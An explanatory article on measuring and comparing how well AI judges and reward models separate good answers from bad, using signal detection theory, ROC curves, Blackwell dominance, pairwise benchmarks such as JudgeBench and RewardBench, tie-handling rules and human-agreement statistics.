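# How to compare the discriminative power of AI judges and reward models

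## What does it mean for one grader to discriminate better than another?

AI judges and reward models grade the output of AI systems. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to read answers and return a verdict, a score or a ranking. A reward model gives each answer a single number. It learns to do this from records of which answers people or other models preferred. When there is more output than people can read, developers use both kinds of grader to rank AI systems, to pick which of several answers a user sees, and to supply the signal a model learns from during training.

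Discrimination is the degree to which a grader's outputs separate good answers from bad ones. People who choose between graders often mistakenly measure something else, such as accuracy, which also depends on leniency, or how readily a grader passes answers. A lenient grader can be more accurate than a strict one when most of the test answers are good, and less accurate when most are bad. Signal detection theory, which developed in the study of human perception, measures discrimination and leniency separately. Around 1950, statisticians also defined precisely when one source of information is better than another for every use.

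### Scores, verdicts and rankings

Graders work in three formats (Sun, Lin and colleagues, *JUDGESTEALER*, 2026). In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer by itself. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. In listwise grading, it ranks a whole set from best to worst. The judge's prompt contains the user's query, the answer or answers, the criteria and perhaps a reference answer, and the judge may explain its verdict. An evaluator can change the criteria by editing the prompt, but the prompt's wording, the order of the answers and the randomness of sampling can also change the verdict. A reward model takes in a query and one answer and returns a number, usually with no explanation. It learns its criteria from its training data.

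Scores can be converted into the other two formats by sorting, but the conversion is imperfect. Sun and colleagues derived pairwise verdicts from judges' scores and found that they matched the same judges' direct pairwise verdicts 88.7% of the time on average, and less often for weaker judges. About one verdict in nine therefore depends on how the question is asked, so a fair test of two graders has to ask both in the same way.

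For reward models the link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, if answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, then

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. To train the model, developers collect pairs in which an annotator chose one answer over the other, then adjust the model so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

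The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves each probability unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned scores approach the true ones "up to an additive constant". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Since the two answers in a training pair normally respond to the same prompt, the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than an answer that scores 2 on another, and may even be worse.

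### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Signal detection theory starts from a simple picture. Each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is good. Good answers tend to give more than bad ones, but the two distributions overlap, and the grader accepts whatever exceeds its threshold. Two rates then describe its behaviour: the hit rate H, the share of good answers it accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of bad answers it accepts. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, discrimination and threshold follow from these rates:

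d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The quantity d' is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The quantity c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those centres, so it is positive for a strict grader and negative for a lenient one.

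Suppose grader A accepts 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, while grader B accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate F | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy when half the answers are good | 72.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy when 90% of the answers are good | 90.5% | 80% |
| d' | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| c | −0.82 | 0.00 |

B scores 7.5 points higher than A on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, but A scores 10.5 points higher than B when nine answers in ten are good. The graders are the same in both rows, and their order flips when the share of good answers passes two thirds. Their d' values are almost the same, so most of the difference between them is in the threshold. If A's owner raised its threshold until c reached zero, A would accept about 79% of good answers and 21% of bad ones, both within a point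 or so of B's rates.

Real judges show the same pattern. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. They held the image, question and answer fixed, and varied only whether a plausible justification came with the answer. Adding a plain justification lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and by 10.7 points for right ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate fell from 40.6% to 17.7% for wrong answers and from 20.7% to 4.8% for right ones. Across the 14 judges, c fell by 0.39 on average, a clear move toward acceptance, while the change in mean d' was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explanation taken from a different question pushed all 14 judges toward rejection instead. Mean accuracy showed almost none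 of this, dropping by less than two points in every condition with a plausible explanation.

A threshold is also fairly easy to change. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a related decision, whether a language model should call a tool. On one benchmark, two models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. The first rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the second called it most of the time, often unnecessarily. The researchers then trained four models from three developers, each to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activations they had shifted slightly. The threshold moved, with no significant change in discrimination. If judges behave likewise, a buyer who rejects a grader for being too lenient may be rejecting one that discriminates well and needs only a different threshold.

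### The ROC curve, AUC and Youden's J

A grader that returns scores has a hit rate (H) and a false-alarm rate (F) for every threshold its user might set. Plotted with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, these pairs form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the grader accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and a perfect grader's curve passes through the top left corner. Changing the threshold moves a grader to a different point on the same curve, whereas a grader that discriminates better has a higher curve.

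The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly drawn good answer scores above a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counted as half. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring a set of positive scores doesn't change it. The choice of answers to draw from does matter, especially for reward models. Suppose a reward model gives the good and bad answers to one prompt 5 and 4, and those to a second prompt 2 and 1. It has ordered both pairs correctly. But if the four answers are pooled, the good answer at 2 scores below the bad one at 4, so one of the four good–bad pairings is wrong and the AUC is 0.75. This is a fault only if someone will compare scores across prompts.

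Many judges return only a yes or a no. Their curve has a single point between the corners, and for that case Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a statistic that the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = H − F

It is the height of the point above the diagonal, and balanced accuracy is the same quantity on another scale, (J + 1)/2. It is also exactly the AUC of a yes/no verdict, once ties count as half. Unlike accuracy, J does not move when the share of good answers changes. It also has a direct practical reading. If two AI systems truly differ by ten points in how often they produce good answers, a judge with J = 0.45 will on average report a gap of 4.5 points, and one with J = 0.60 a gap of 6. Collot and colleagues describe a real case in which two judges looked for safety violations among 1,000 responses, 8.3%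 of which were violations. The first caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest; the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Accuracy favoured the second, 0.90 to 0.85, because so few responses were violations at all. J favoured the first, 0.61 to 0.49. (Chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, also shifts with the share of each class.)

A weakness of J is that it measures a grader at only one threshold. Graders A and B have J values of 0.45 and 0.60, although their d' values differ by only 0.04. A's lower J mostly reflects a poorly set threshold. J is therefore more useful than d' to someone who must use the verdicts as they come, but not to someone who can reset the threshold.

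d' can settle which grader is better only if the two distributions of evidence are equally wide, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three language models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. When an ROC curve is plotted with both axes in z units, equal widths produce a line of slope 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and close to 0.5 in some. These models were assessing their own answers, so a judge reading someone else's work may behave differently. But a slope below 1 could reverse the ranking in the example. If both graders have a slope of 1, B's curve lies above A's everywhere, by at most 1.5 percentage points. If both have a slope of 0.6, A's curve lies above B's, and at B's false-alarm rate of 20%, A would accept 87% of good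 answers compared with B's 80%. One pair of rates per grader isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but graded output, such as a rating scale or the probabilities a judge assigns to "yes" and "no", can distinguish them because it supplies more points on the curve.

AUC needs no such assumption about shape, but it averages over thresholds that nobody may intend to use. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, make this exact for a team that can review only a fraction of a system's answers and sends the lowest-scoring ones to a human. Average the share of errors caught over every possible review budget, from none of the answers to all of them, and the result is

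π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC,

where π is the share of answers that are wrong. A budget of 80% therefore counts for as much as a budget of 5%. They compared a judge's own yes/no probability with a small classifier that they had trained on the judge's internal activations. For one model, on a set of school mathematics problems, the AUC comparison established no difference between the two. With a budget of 5%, the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

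### When one grader is better for every decision

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from three earlier authors, under which one experiment is more informative than another if its user can do at least as well in every possible decision. An "experiment" here is anything that gives signals about an unknown state of the world. A grader qualifies because its score is a signal about whether an answer is good or bad. By Blackwell's theorem, the first experiment is more informative exactly when someone with only its signals could imitate the second by adding random noise to them.

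When there are only two states, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that all the ways of comparing experiments are equivalent and depend only on the two kinds of error, which for a grader are false alarms and misses. Grader 1 is therefore at least as good as grader 2 for every decision if its ROC curve is nowhere below grader 2's. Any dents in the curves should be replaced with straight lines before comparing them, because users can reach the points on those lines by choosing at random between two thresholds. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) gives a short proof that comparing these errors is enough. Any decision with many possible actions breaks down into a sum of choices between two actions, and each of those amounts to accepting or rejecting with some relative weight on false alarms and misses. A grader that is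 at least as good at every weighting is therefore at least as good for every decision.

If users see only verdicts, graders A and B both fail this test. Someone with B's verdicts who wants A's leniency can accept a random 37.5% of what B rejects. This raises the false-alarm rate to A's 50%, but the hit rate reaches only 87.5%, compared with A's 95%. Someone with A's verdicts who wants B's strictness can reject a random 60% of what A accepts. This lowers the false-alarm rate to B's 20%, but the hit rate falls to 38%, compared with B's 80%. Neither grader can imitate the other, and their curves cross.

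The choice then depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of good answers, g the gain from accepting a good one and l the loss from accepting a bad one. Each grader is worth p·g·H − (1 − p)·l·F per answer, so A is the better choice only when p·g is more than twice (1 − p)·l. When 90% of answers are good and g equals l, p·g is 9 times (1 − p)·l, and A is clearly better. If l is ten times g, the ratio falls to 0.9 and B is better, even though A is more accurate on the same test set.

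When two graders' curves cross, no summary statistic can rank them without assuming a set of stakes. AUC, J and accuracy each make that assumption implicitly. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of medical classification, draws the same conclusion about human judgements: without dominance "there is no context-free ranking", and the value of a set of beliefs depends on the point at which a doctor would intervene.

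The two-state picture also treats all bad answers as equally bad. Accepting either a coding answer with a clumsy variable name or one that deletes the user's files counts as one false alarm. When some mistakes matter more than others, a grader that is right more often can still be less useful. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for choices between two options. One source of information can produce more consistent and more confident choices than another but yield a lower expected payoff, because payoff depends on how much is at stake in each mistake.

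### Items, reference labels and the decision

Any measure of a grader's discrimination depends on the items in the test. If we replace half of the bad answers in the example with gibberish that both graders reject, A's false-alarm rate drops from 50% to 25% and B's from 20% to 10%. Their J values are now equal at 0.70, and A has overtaken B on d', 2.32 to 2.12. Neither grader has improved. The new bad answers are easy to reject, and A gains more from them because it had more false alarms to begin with. Threshold estimates also depend on the items. Dong and colleagues point out that a value of c estimated from yes/no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks have no common zero.

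J also depends on the reference labels, the verdicts used to check the grader. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random in a balanced test, every J shrinks by a fifth, so A's becomes 0.36 and B's 0.48. B still scores higher than A, but the narrower gap takes more items to detect. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. When Cacioli had a sample of automatically marked answers checked by hand, the rate of missed matches (correct answers that the marker had scored as wrong) was 30.1%, and wordy answers accounted for about a third of the misses. Such errors would favor a grader that also tends to mark wordy correct answers as wrong over one that judges them correctly.

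Which grader discriminates better also depends on the decision it will be used for. A filter that withholds dangerous answers operates at one threshold, while a team with time to review one answer in twenty cares mainly about the lowest scores. Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers. According to *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), its performance comes to depend on the bottom left corner of the ROC curve as n grows, and two graders can perform equally well at small n but differ at larger n. Someone who has not yet decided how to use the grader can still measure its whole curve, and may be lucky enough to find that one candidate's curve lies above the other's throughout.

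## How do pairwise discrimination tests work?

A pairwise test shows a grader two answers to the same prompt, one of which the tester has labeled as better, and records which one the grader prefers. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the grader agrees with the label. This is AUC computed within each prompt, so the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores has no effect. A judge that only picks a winner can also be tested this way, without a threshold for "good".

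### Building a pair

The tester first chooses prompts. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems, because each has a known answer or a program that can check a solution.

Each prompt needs a better and a worse answer. Taking them from two different models is easy, but a judge might recognise the winner by its style, or favour answers from its own model family. Tan and colleagues instead sampled several answers to each question from one model, GPT-4o, and kept the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Another method is to add errors to a good answer, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object that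 planted errors don't look like the errors models make by themselves.

The reference label can come from a program, people or another AI system, and each source makes mistakes. The programs behind JudgeBench marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so Tan and colleagues had a second model check the answers and dropped those on which the program and model disagreed. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score answers and paired those with different but fairly close scores. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs in a sample.

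People also often see no difference. In Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues' *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators called a tie in 13.8% of judgements of overall quality and 72.4% of judgements of truthfulness. Many tests leave out tied pairs, so they don't check whether a grader picks a winner when people see no difference.

### Showing the pair in both orders

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a standard way of loading the RewardBench test that always puts the better answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Shuffling the order lowers that judge's score to 50%, but its position bias still distorts individual verdicts, so careful testers show each pair twice, once in each order.

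Position bias resembles leniency. Suppose a judge picks the first answer unless the second seems better by some margin. It will give the same verdict in both orders when one answer is clearly better, but pick whichever comes first when the two are close. Such a judge may discriminate well even if its verdicts often change with the order.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, reversed the order of the answers in 1,850 pairs to see how often verdicts changed. GPT-4.1 mini picked the first answer in both orders on 83 of 350 JudgeBench pairs, and the second answer in both orders on 16. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of the same pairs. JEV, a fast commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text, flipped more often on close calls. It changed its verdict on 46% of pairs when its confidence was below 0.6, but on only 3 of 1,293 when its confidence was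 0.9 or more. But 70% of Qwen3.5's flips came at a confidence of 0.9 or above, so high confidence does not indicate a stable verdict for every judge. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that all 26 judges it tested on code were sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers. Reward models that score each answer separately have no position bias.

### Contradictions, ties and the chance level

If the two orders produce different verdicts, the tester needs a rule. Where a judge gives probabilities, Li and colleagues average them:

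p(x better) = ½ [p(x better, x shown first) + p(x better, x shown second)]

The answer with the higher average wins. For JEV this raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

Tan and colleagues use a stricter rule for plain verdicts. A judge gets credit if it picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Contradictions and double ties count as errors. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random each time gets credit on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Several judges scored well under 50%, down to 13% for PandaLM, but this doesn't necessarily mean they preferred wrong answers.

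The rule also favours reward models over judges. A reward model that scores each answer separately gives the same verdict both times a pair is shown, so it never loses points for inconsistency. The best reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, but only Sonnet's score could have been lowered by inconsistent verdicts.

Three invented graders show how much depends on the treatment of ties. Each has judged the same 100 pairs.

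| | Right | Wrong | Tie | Accuracy, ties dropped | Accuracy, ties as half | Accuracy, ties as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader C | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% | **70%** |
| Grader D | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% | **72.5%** | 60% |
| Grader E | 36 | 4 | 60 | **90%** | 66% | 36% |

Each rule for scoring ties produces a different winner. Counting a tie as half correct matches the definition of AUC and suits a user who would settle ties by tossing a coin. Dropping ties makes sense for a user who will send every tie to a human reviewer, but the accuracy figure is misleading unless the share of ties is reported with it. Counting ties as errors is appropriate when a tie is as useless to the user as a wrong verdict.

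### What the main tests measure

Researchers compare graders mainly on five tests. The table shows the highest scores that Norman and colleagues report for RewardBench and JudgeBench, and that Li and colleagues report for the other three.

| Test | Size | Better and worse answers | Chance | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | A chosen and a rejected answer, from many sources | 50% | 95.6% |
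| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | One good answer among four | 25% | 79.0%, on 100 prompts |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | A better answer and a subtly worse one, each in three styles | 50% | 90.1%, when the worse answer is the more elaborate |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | An objectively right and an objectively wrong answer | 50% with one showing | 96.4%, on 350 pairs |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 16,038 human votes; 2,555 prompts with checkable answers | The answer users preferred; the answer that passed a check | 50% | 88.2%, on 400 checkable pairs |

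RewardBench takes its pairs from older material. According to Frick and colleagues, some pairs are chat answers with hand-verified labels, some compare correct code with buggy code, and others compare a proper refusal with an improper one. The total score therefore combines the ability to judge chat answers, code and refusals, so two graders can reach the same total with different strengths.

In RewardBench 2, the grader has to rank one good answer above three others, so it fails the item if it misjudges any of them. Zhou and colleagues used a similar format in RMB and found it harder than pairs. GPT-4o chose the more helpful answer in 81.5% of pairs, but ranked the best answer above all its listed rivals only 63.9% of the time. InternLM2-20B-Reward and Gemini 1.5 Pro both chose the more helpful answer in 76.3% of pairs, but found the best of several answers 58.5% and 53.6% of the time, respectively.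 These best-of-several scores are more informative than pairwise accuracy for someone choosing a grader for best-of-n selection.

RM-Bench tests whether a grader can separate substance from style. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and each answer comes in three styles, from plain to elaborate, which makes nine pairs. In a third of the pairs, the worse answer is more elaborate. Li and colleagues tested three graders on 500 of the prompts. JEV was right 85.4% of the time when the two answers shared a style, but only 76.6% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.8% to 90.1%. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 fell to 70.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate, the lowest of the three, although it had the highest score on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader can find the best of four answers. That lead could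 be luck, since it is based on only 100 prompts, but resisting a misleading style and finding the best of four answers seem to be separate abilities.

Preference Proxy Evaluations has two halves. The first uses votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and excludes ties when measuring accuracy. For the second, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from one model and checked each automatically. They generally discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, then drew pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 2024, the best grader in this half, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% accuracy. Claude 3.5 reached 68% with one judging prompt and 59% with another. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.2% on a sample of these pairs.

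Scores have risen the most on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, then among the strongest judges, scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. By the time Tan and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had reached 80.9%. In tests that Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%. Different prompting and scoring account for about 10 of the 40 points between GPT-4o's 56.6% and Gemini's 96.4%, since GPT-4o itself scored 66.7% in the 2026 tests.

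Even the order of the top two is uncertain. Opus leads Gemini on Cohen's kappa, 0.875 to 0.841, but trails on accuracy. With two possible labels and so few errors, the two measures should rank the judges the same way if they cover the same items. The accuracy figures probably leave out some pairs on which a judge returned a tie or no usable verdict, the same omission that put grader E first in the example.

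Scores depend just as much on the test settings. Li and colleagues used the same 350 pairs as Norman and colleagues, but asked for a verdict and probabilities with no explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 90.9%, compared with 96.4% and 81.2% in Norman and colleagues' test. GPT-5.4 probably did better partly because Li and colleagues let it reason briefly before answering, while Norman and colleagues had switched its reasoning off. A JudgeBench score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, reasoning setting and scoring rule, and a buyer who changes any of these should test again.

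The model that wrote the answers can also affect which judge ranks higher. On pairs made from GPT-4o's answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 64.3% to 56.6%. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Sonnet's answers, Sonnet dropped to 44.8% and GPT-4o led with 53.9%. The method selects questions that the source model answers unreliably, so the test is unfair to that model.

### Why a test stops separating graders

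In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 scores 90.9% on RewardBench and the much newer GPT-6 Astra scores 92.5%. The gap is 1.6 points on RewardBench but 21.4 points on JudgeBench, so a buyer who looked only at RewardBench would see little reason to pay for the stronger judge.

Easy pairs are one cause. Li and colleagues pooled 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and a test of factual accuracy, and sorted them by how many of 13 other judges got each one wrong. All 13 were right on 3,286 items, about two thirds, and on those JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 scored 99.7%. Those items cost money to run but don't help determine which of the two is better. The difference between them came from items of medium difficulty. JEV trailed by 13 points on items that three to five of the other judges got wrong, and by 15 points on items that six to nine got wrong.

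Label noise dominates scores on the hardest items. On the 311 items that at least ten of the 13 judges got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%, and many of the labels are questionable. If 8% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect grader scores only 92%, and a grader that scores higher must be reproducing some of the mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues had annotators compare a sample of RewardBench pairs, the annotators' choices matched the labels on 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of the harmlessness pairs. Some mismatches may reflect taste rather than error, but a gap of a point or two near the top of such a test deserves little trust.

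Noise can hide a real difference as well. JEV and GPT-6 tied on RewardBench at 92.5%. A member of Li and colleagues' team then reviewed disputed items in a sample of 400 pairs, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Of the 29 pairs on which the two judges disagreed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5, and could not decide the rest. On the corrected labels GPT-6 led by 3 points. (How many pairs a difference of that size requires is a question of statistics, which a later section takes up.)

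A test can also lose discriminative power because its content leaks into training. Tan and colleagues suspect this happened with RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, where the strongest model had already reached 97%, because developers widely use one of the underlying datasets to train reward models. JudgeBench is easier to update because its method works on any difficult set of questions with checkable answers. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems, so JudgeBench will need new pairs as models learn to solve the current questions.

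### Labelling only the disagreements

If most pairs reveal nothing about which of two graders is better, it makes sense to look for the pairs that do. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, built a test on this idea. They took 1,000 prompts from six existing benchmarks, rewrote them to make it less likely that the reward models had seen them in training, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer. The researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, and then, for every two reward models, searched for the answer pairs (x, y) with the largest value of

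D = | [s₁(x) − s₁(y)] − [s₂(x) − s₂(y)] |,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' rescaled scores. If the first model prefers x by 0.6 and the second prefers y by 0.5, D is 1.1. If both prefer x, by 0.6 and 0.1, D is only 0.5. The search needs no labels, so the pool can be as large as the computing budget allows.

Ten reward models form 45 match-ups. Taking the top ten answer pairs from each match-up gave 450 pairs to label, compared with 10,000 in the whole pool. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each pair, and on a sample of 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. A reward model won a point when it agreed with Claude and its opponent did not, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the points into a ranking. The ranking stayed nearly the same over five runs with new prompts and answers, whereas using ten randomly chosen pairs per match-up gave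 unstable results.

The order differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of the pairs selected for its match-ups. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does far better on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked low in other tests. It came 14th of 19 graders in RMB and near the bottom on the checkable pairs of Preference Proxy Evaluations, where it averaged 56%.

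Both kinds of result can be right, because selected pairs cannot measure average accuracy. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the label, so their agreement rates on such pairs must average 50%. The ten rates that Luo and colleagues report average 49.9%. A rate of 24.9% means that the label usually favored the opponent in the model's most extreme disagreements, but it does not measure the model's accuracy on the thousands of pairs where it agreed with its opponents.

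Suppose two reward models agree on 9,500 of 10,000 pairs, and the first is right on 400 of the 500 disputed ones. The first model then scores 80% on the disputed pairs and the second scores 20%. If both models are right on 9,000 of the undisputed pairs, their overall accuracies are 94% and 91%. If they are right on only 5,000, their accuracies are 54% and 51%. A test that uses only the disputed pairs can't distinguish these two cases, because it leaves out the errors that all the models share.

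The method can even rank two models differently than average accuracy does. Luo and colleagues took only the ten most extreme disagreements per match-up, and a model that loses those may still win most of the milder ones. The rescaling also distorts the comparison, because one extremely high or low score squeezes a model's other scores together and changes which pairs the search picks. The method is better for finding how a reward model fails than for predicting how often it will. The selected pairs can also be used as training data. Further training on 4,500 of them raised one reward model's score on RewardBench 2 from 56.8% to 59.9%, though its scores on safety and one other category fell.

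### Do judges compare more reliably than they score?

All these tests rely on comparisons, and recent evidence suggests that judges are better at comparing than at scoring. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found that AI judges' comparisons were 7 to 10 points more accurate than verdicts derived from separate scores, with a larger gap for the stronger judge. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges to predict the performance of 16 newer models. Pairwise judging typically reduced squared error by 0.78 compared with absolute scoring, while swapping one strong judge for another typically shifted the error by 0.30.

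The largest gap between pairwise comparison and rubric scoring comes from legal work. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), a joint project with Stanford Law School and the legal AI company Harvey, generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers against a rubric, a list of set criteria, and also compared them in pairs. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparing took less than half the time, and AI graders showed the same pattern. Part of the gap may come from poor rubrics, because a rubric directs attention to listed criteria, whereas a comparison lets the lawyer weigh anything that seems important.

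Pairwise comparison plausibly still has an advantage over scoring, because a judge that scores answers one at a time has to hold the same standard throughout, and any drift adds noise. In a comparison, the judge applies the same standard to both answers at once. Coarse scales also produce ties, because a judge scoring from 1 to 5 may give a 4 to two answers that it could tell apart side by side.

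Even when a judge compares two items directly, it still struggles to rank them if they are close in quality. Yu trained a simulated lander on an AI judge's comparisons, and it landed far less often than one trained on error-free comparisons. Nearly every attempt fails early in training, and the judge was close to chance at deciding which of two similar failures was less bad.

Comparing every pair also takes more judge calls than scoring, and the gap widens as the number of answers grows. Ranking ten answers by comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 calls, while scoring them takes ten. A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are unacceptable, so a filter that must block dangerous answers still needs a score or a yes/no verdict on each one.

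## How much does agreement with human judgement show?

Many reference labels come from people, so developers often rate a grader by how closely it agrees with human judgements. The measured agreement depends on the formula, how ties are treated and how well people agree with each other. A judge that often agrees with people can still discriminate poorly, and it is possible to discriminate perfectly without ever agreeing with them.

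### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement, or exact match, is the share of items on which the grader and the human give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but two raters who guess will also agree on some items, especially if there are few categories or one category dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It suits two raters and unordered categories, such as "first answer better", "second answer better" and "tie".

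On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats 4 against 5 as just as bad a mismatch as 1 against 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure disagreement, for example by squared distance. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with items that some raters skipped.

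Rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures only whether the grader puts items in the same order as people do, so it suits scores used for ranking.

Suppose people give eight answers the scores 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. A harsh judge scores every answer one point lower. An erratic judge matches the human score on six answers, but gives a 5 to one of the 2s and a 2 to one of the 5s.

| | Harsh judge | Erratic judge |
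|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AUC, counting 4 and 5 as good | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The harsh judge never gives the same score as the human, but it puts the answers in the same order, and adding one point to each of its scores would make them all match. No such adjustment would correct the erratic judge's scores. Like accuracy, raw agreement and kappa depend on the threshold as well as on discrimination, so they can rank the worse discriminator higher. Rank correlation and AUC are better measures for someone who can rescale the scores.

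### How ties inflate the gap on MT-Bench

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published a comparison of 21 AI judges based on about 541,000 judgements. Besides JudgeBench and RewardBench, they used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers in which experts voted for one answer or called a tie. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, and agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates discrimination because it lacks this correction.

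Chance agreement alone can't produce a gap that large. With two equally common verdicts, p_e is 0.5, and 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common verdicts, which is how Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench, p_e is one third and kappa is 0.77. Kappa would fall to 0.511 only if p_e were 0.69, which with two verdicts would require one of them to make up about four fifths of the labels.

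The rest of the gap comes from ties. Norman and colleagues' raw agreement leaves out the pairs that experts called a tie, but their kappa evidently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 implies raw agreement of about 67% on all pairs, so this difference in handling ties accounts for roughly half of the 34-point gap. If Gemini never called a tie, chance agreement would be about 42%, and ties would account for 13 of the 34 points.

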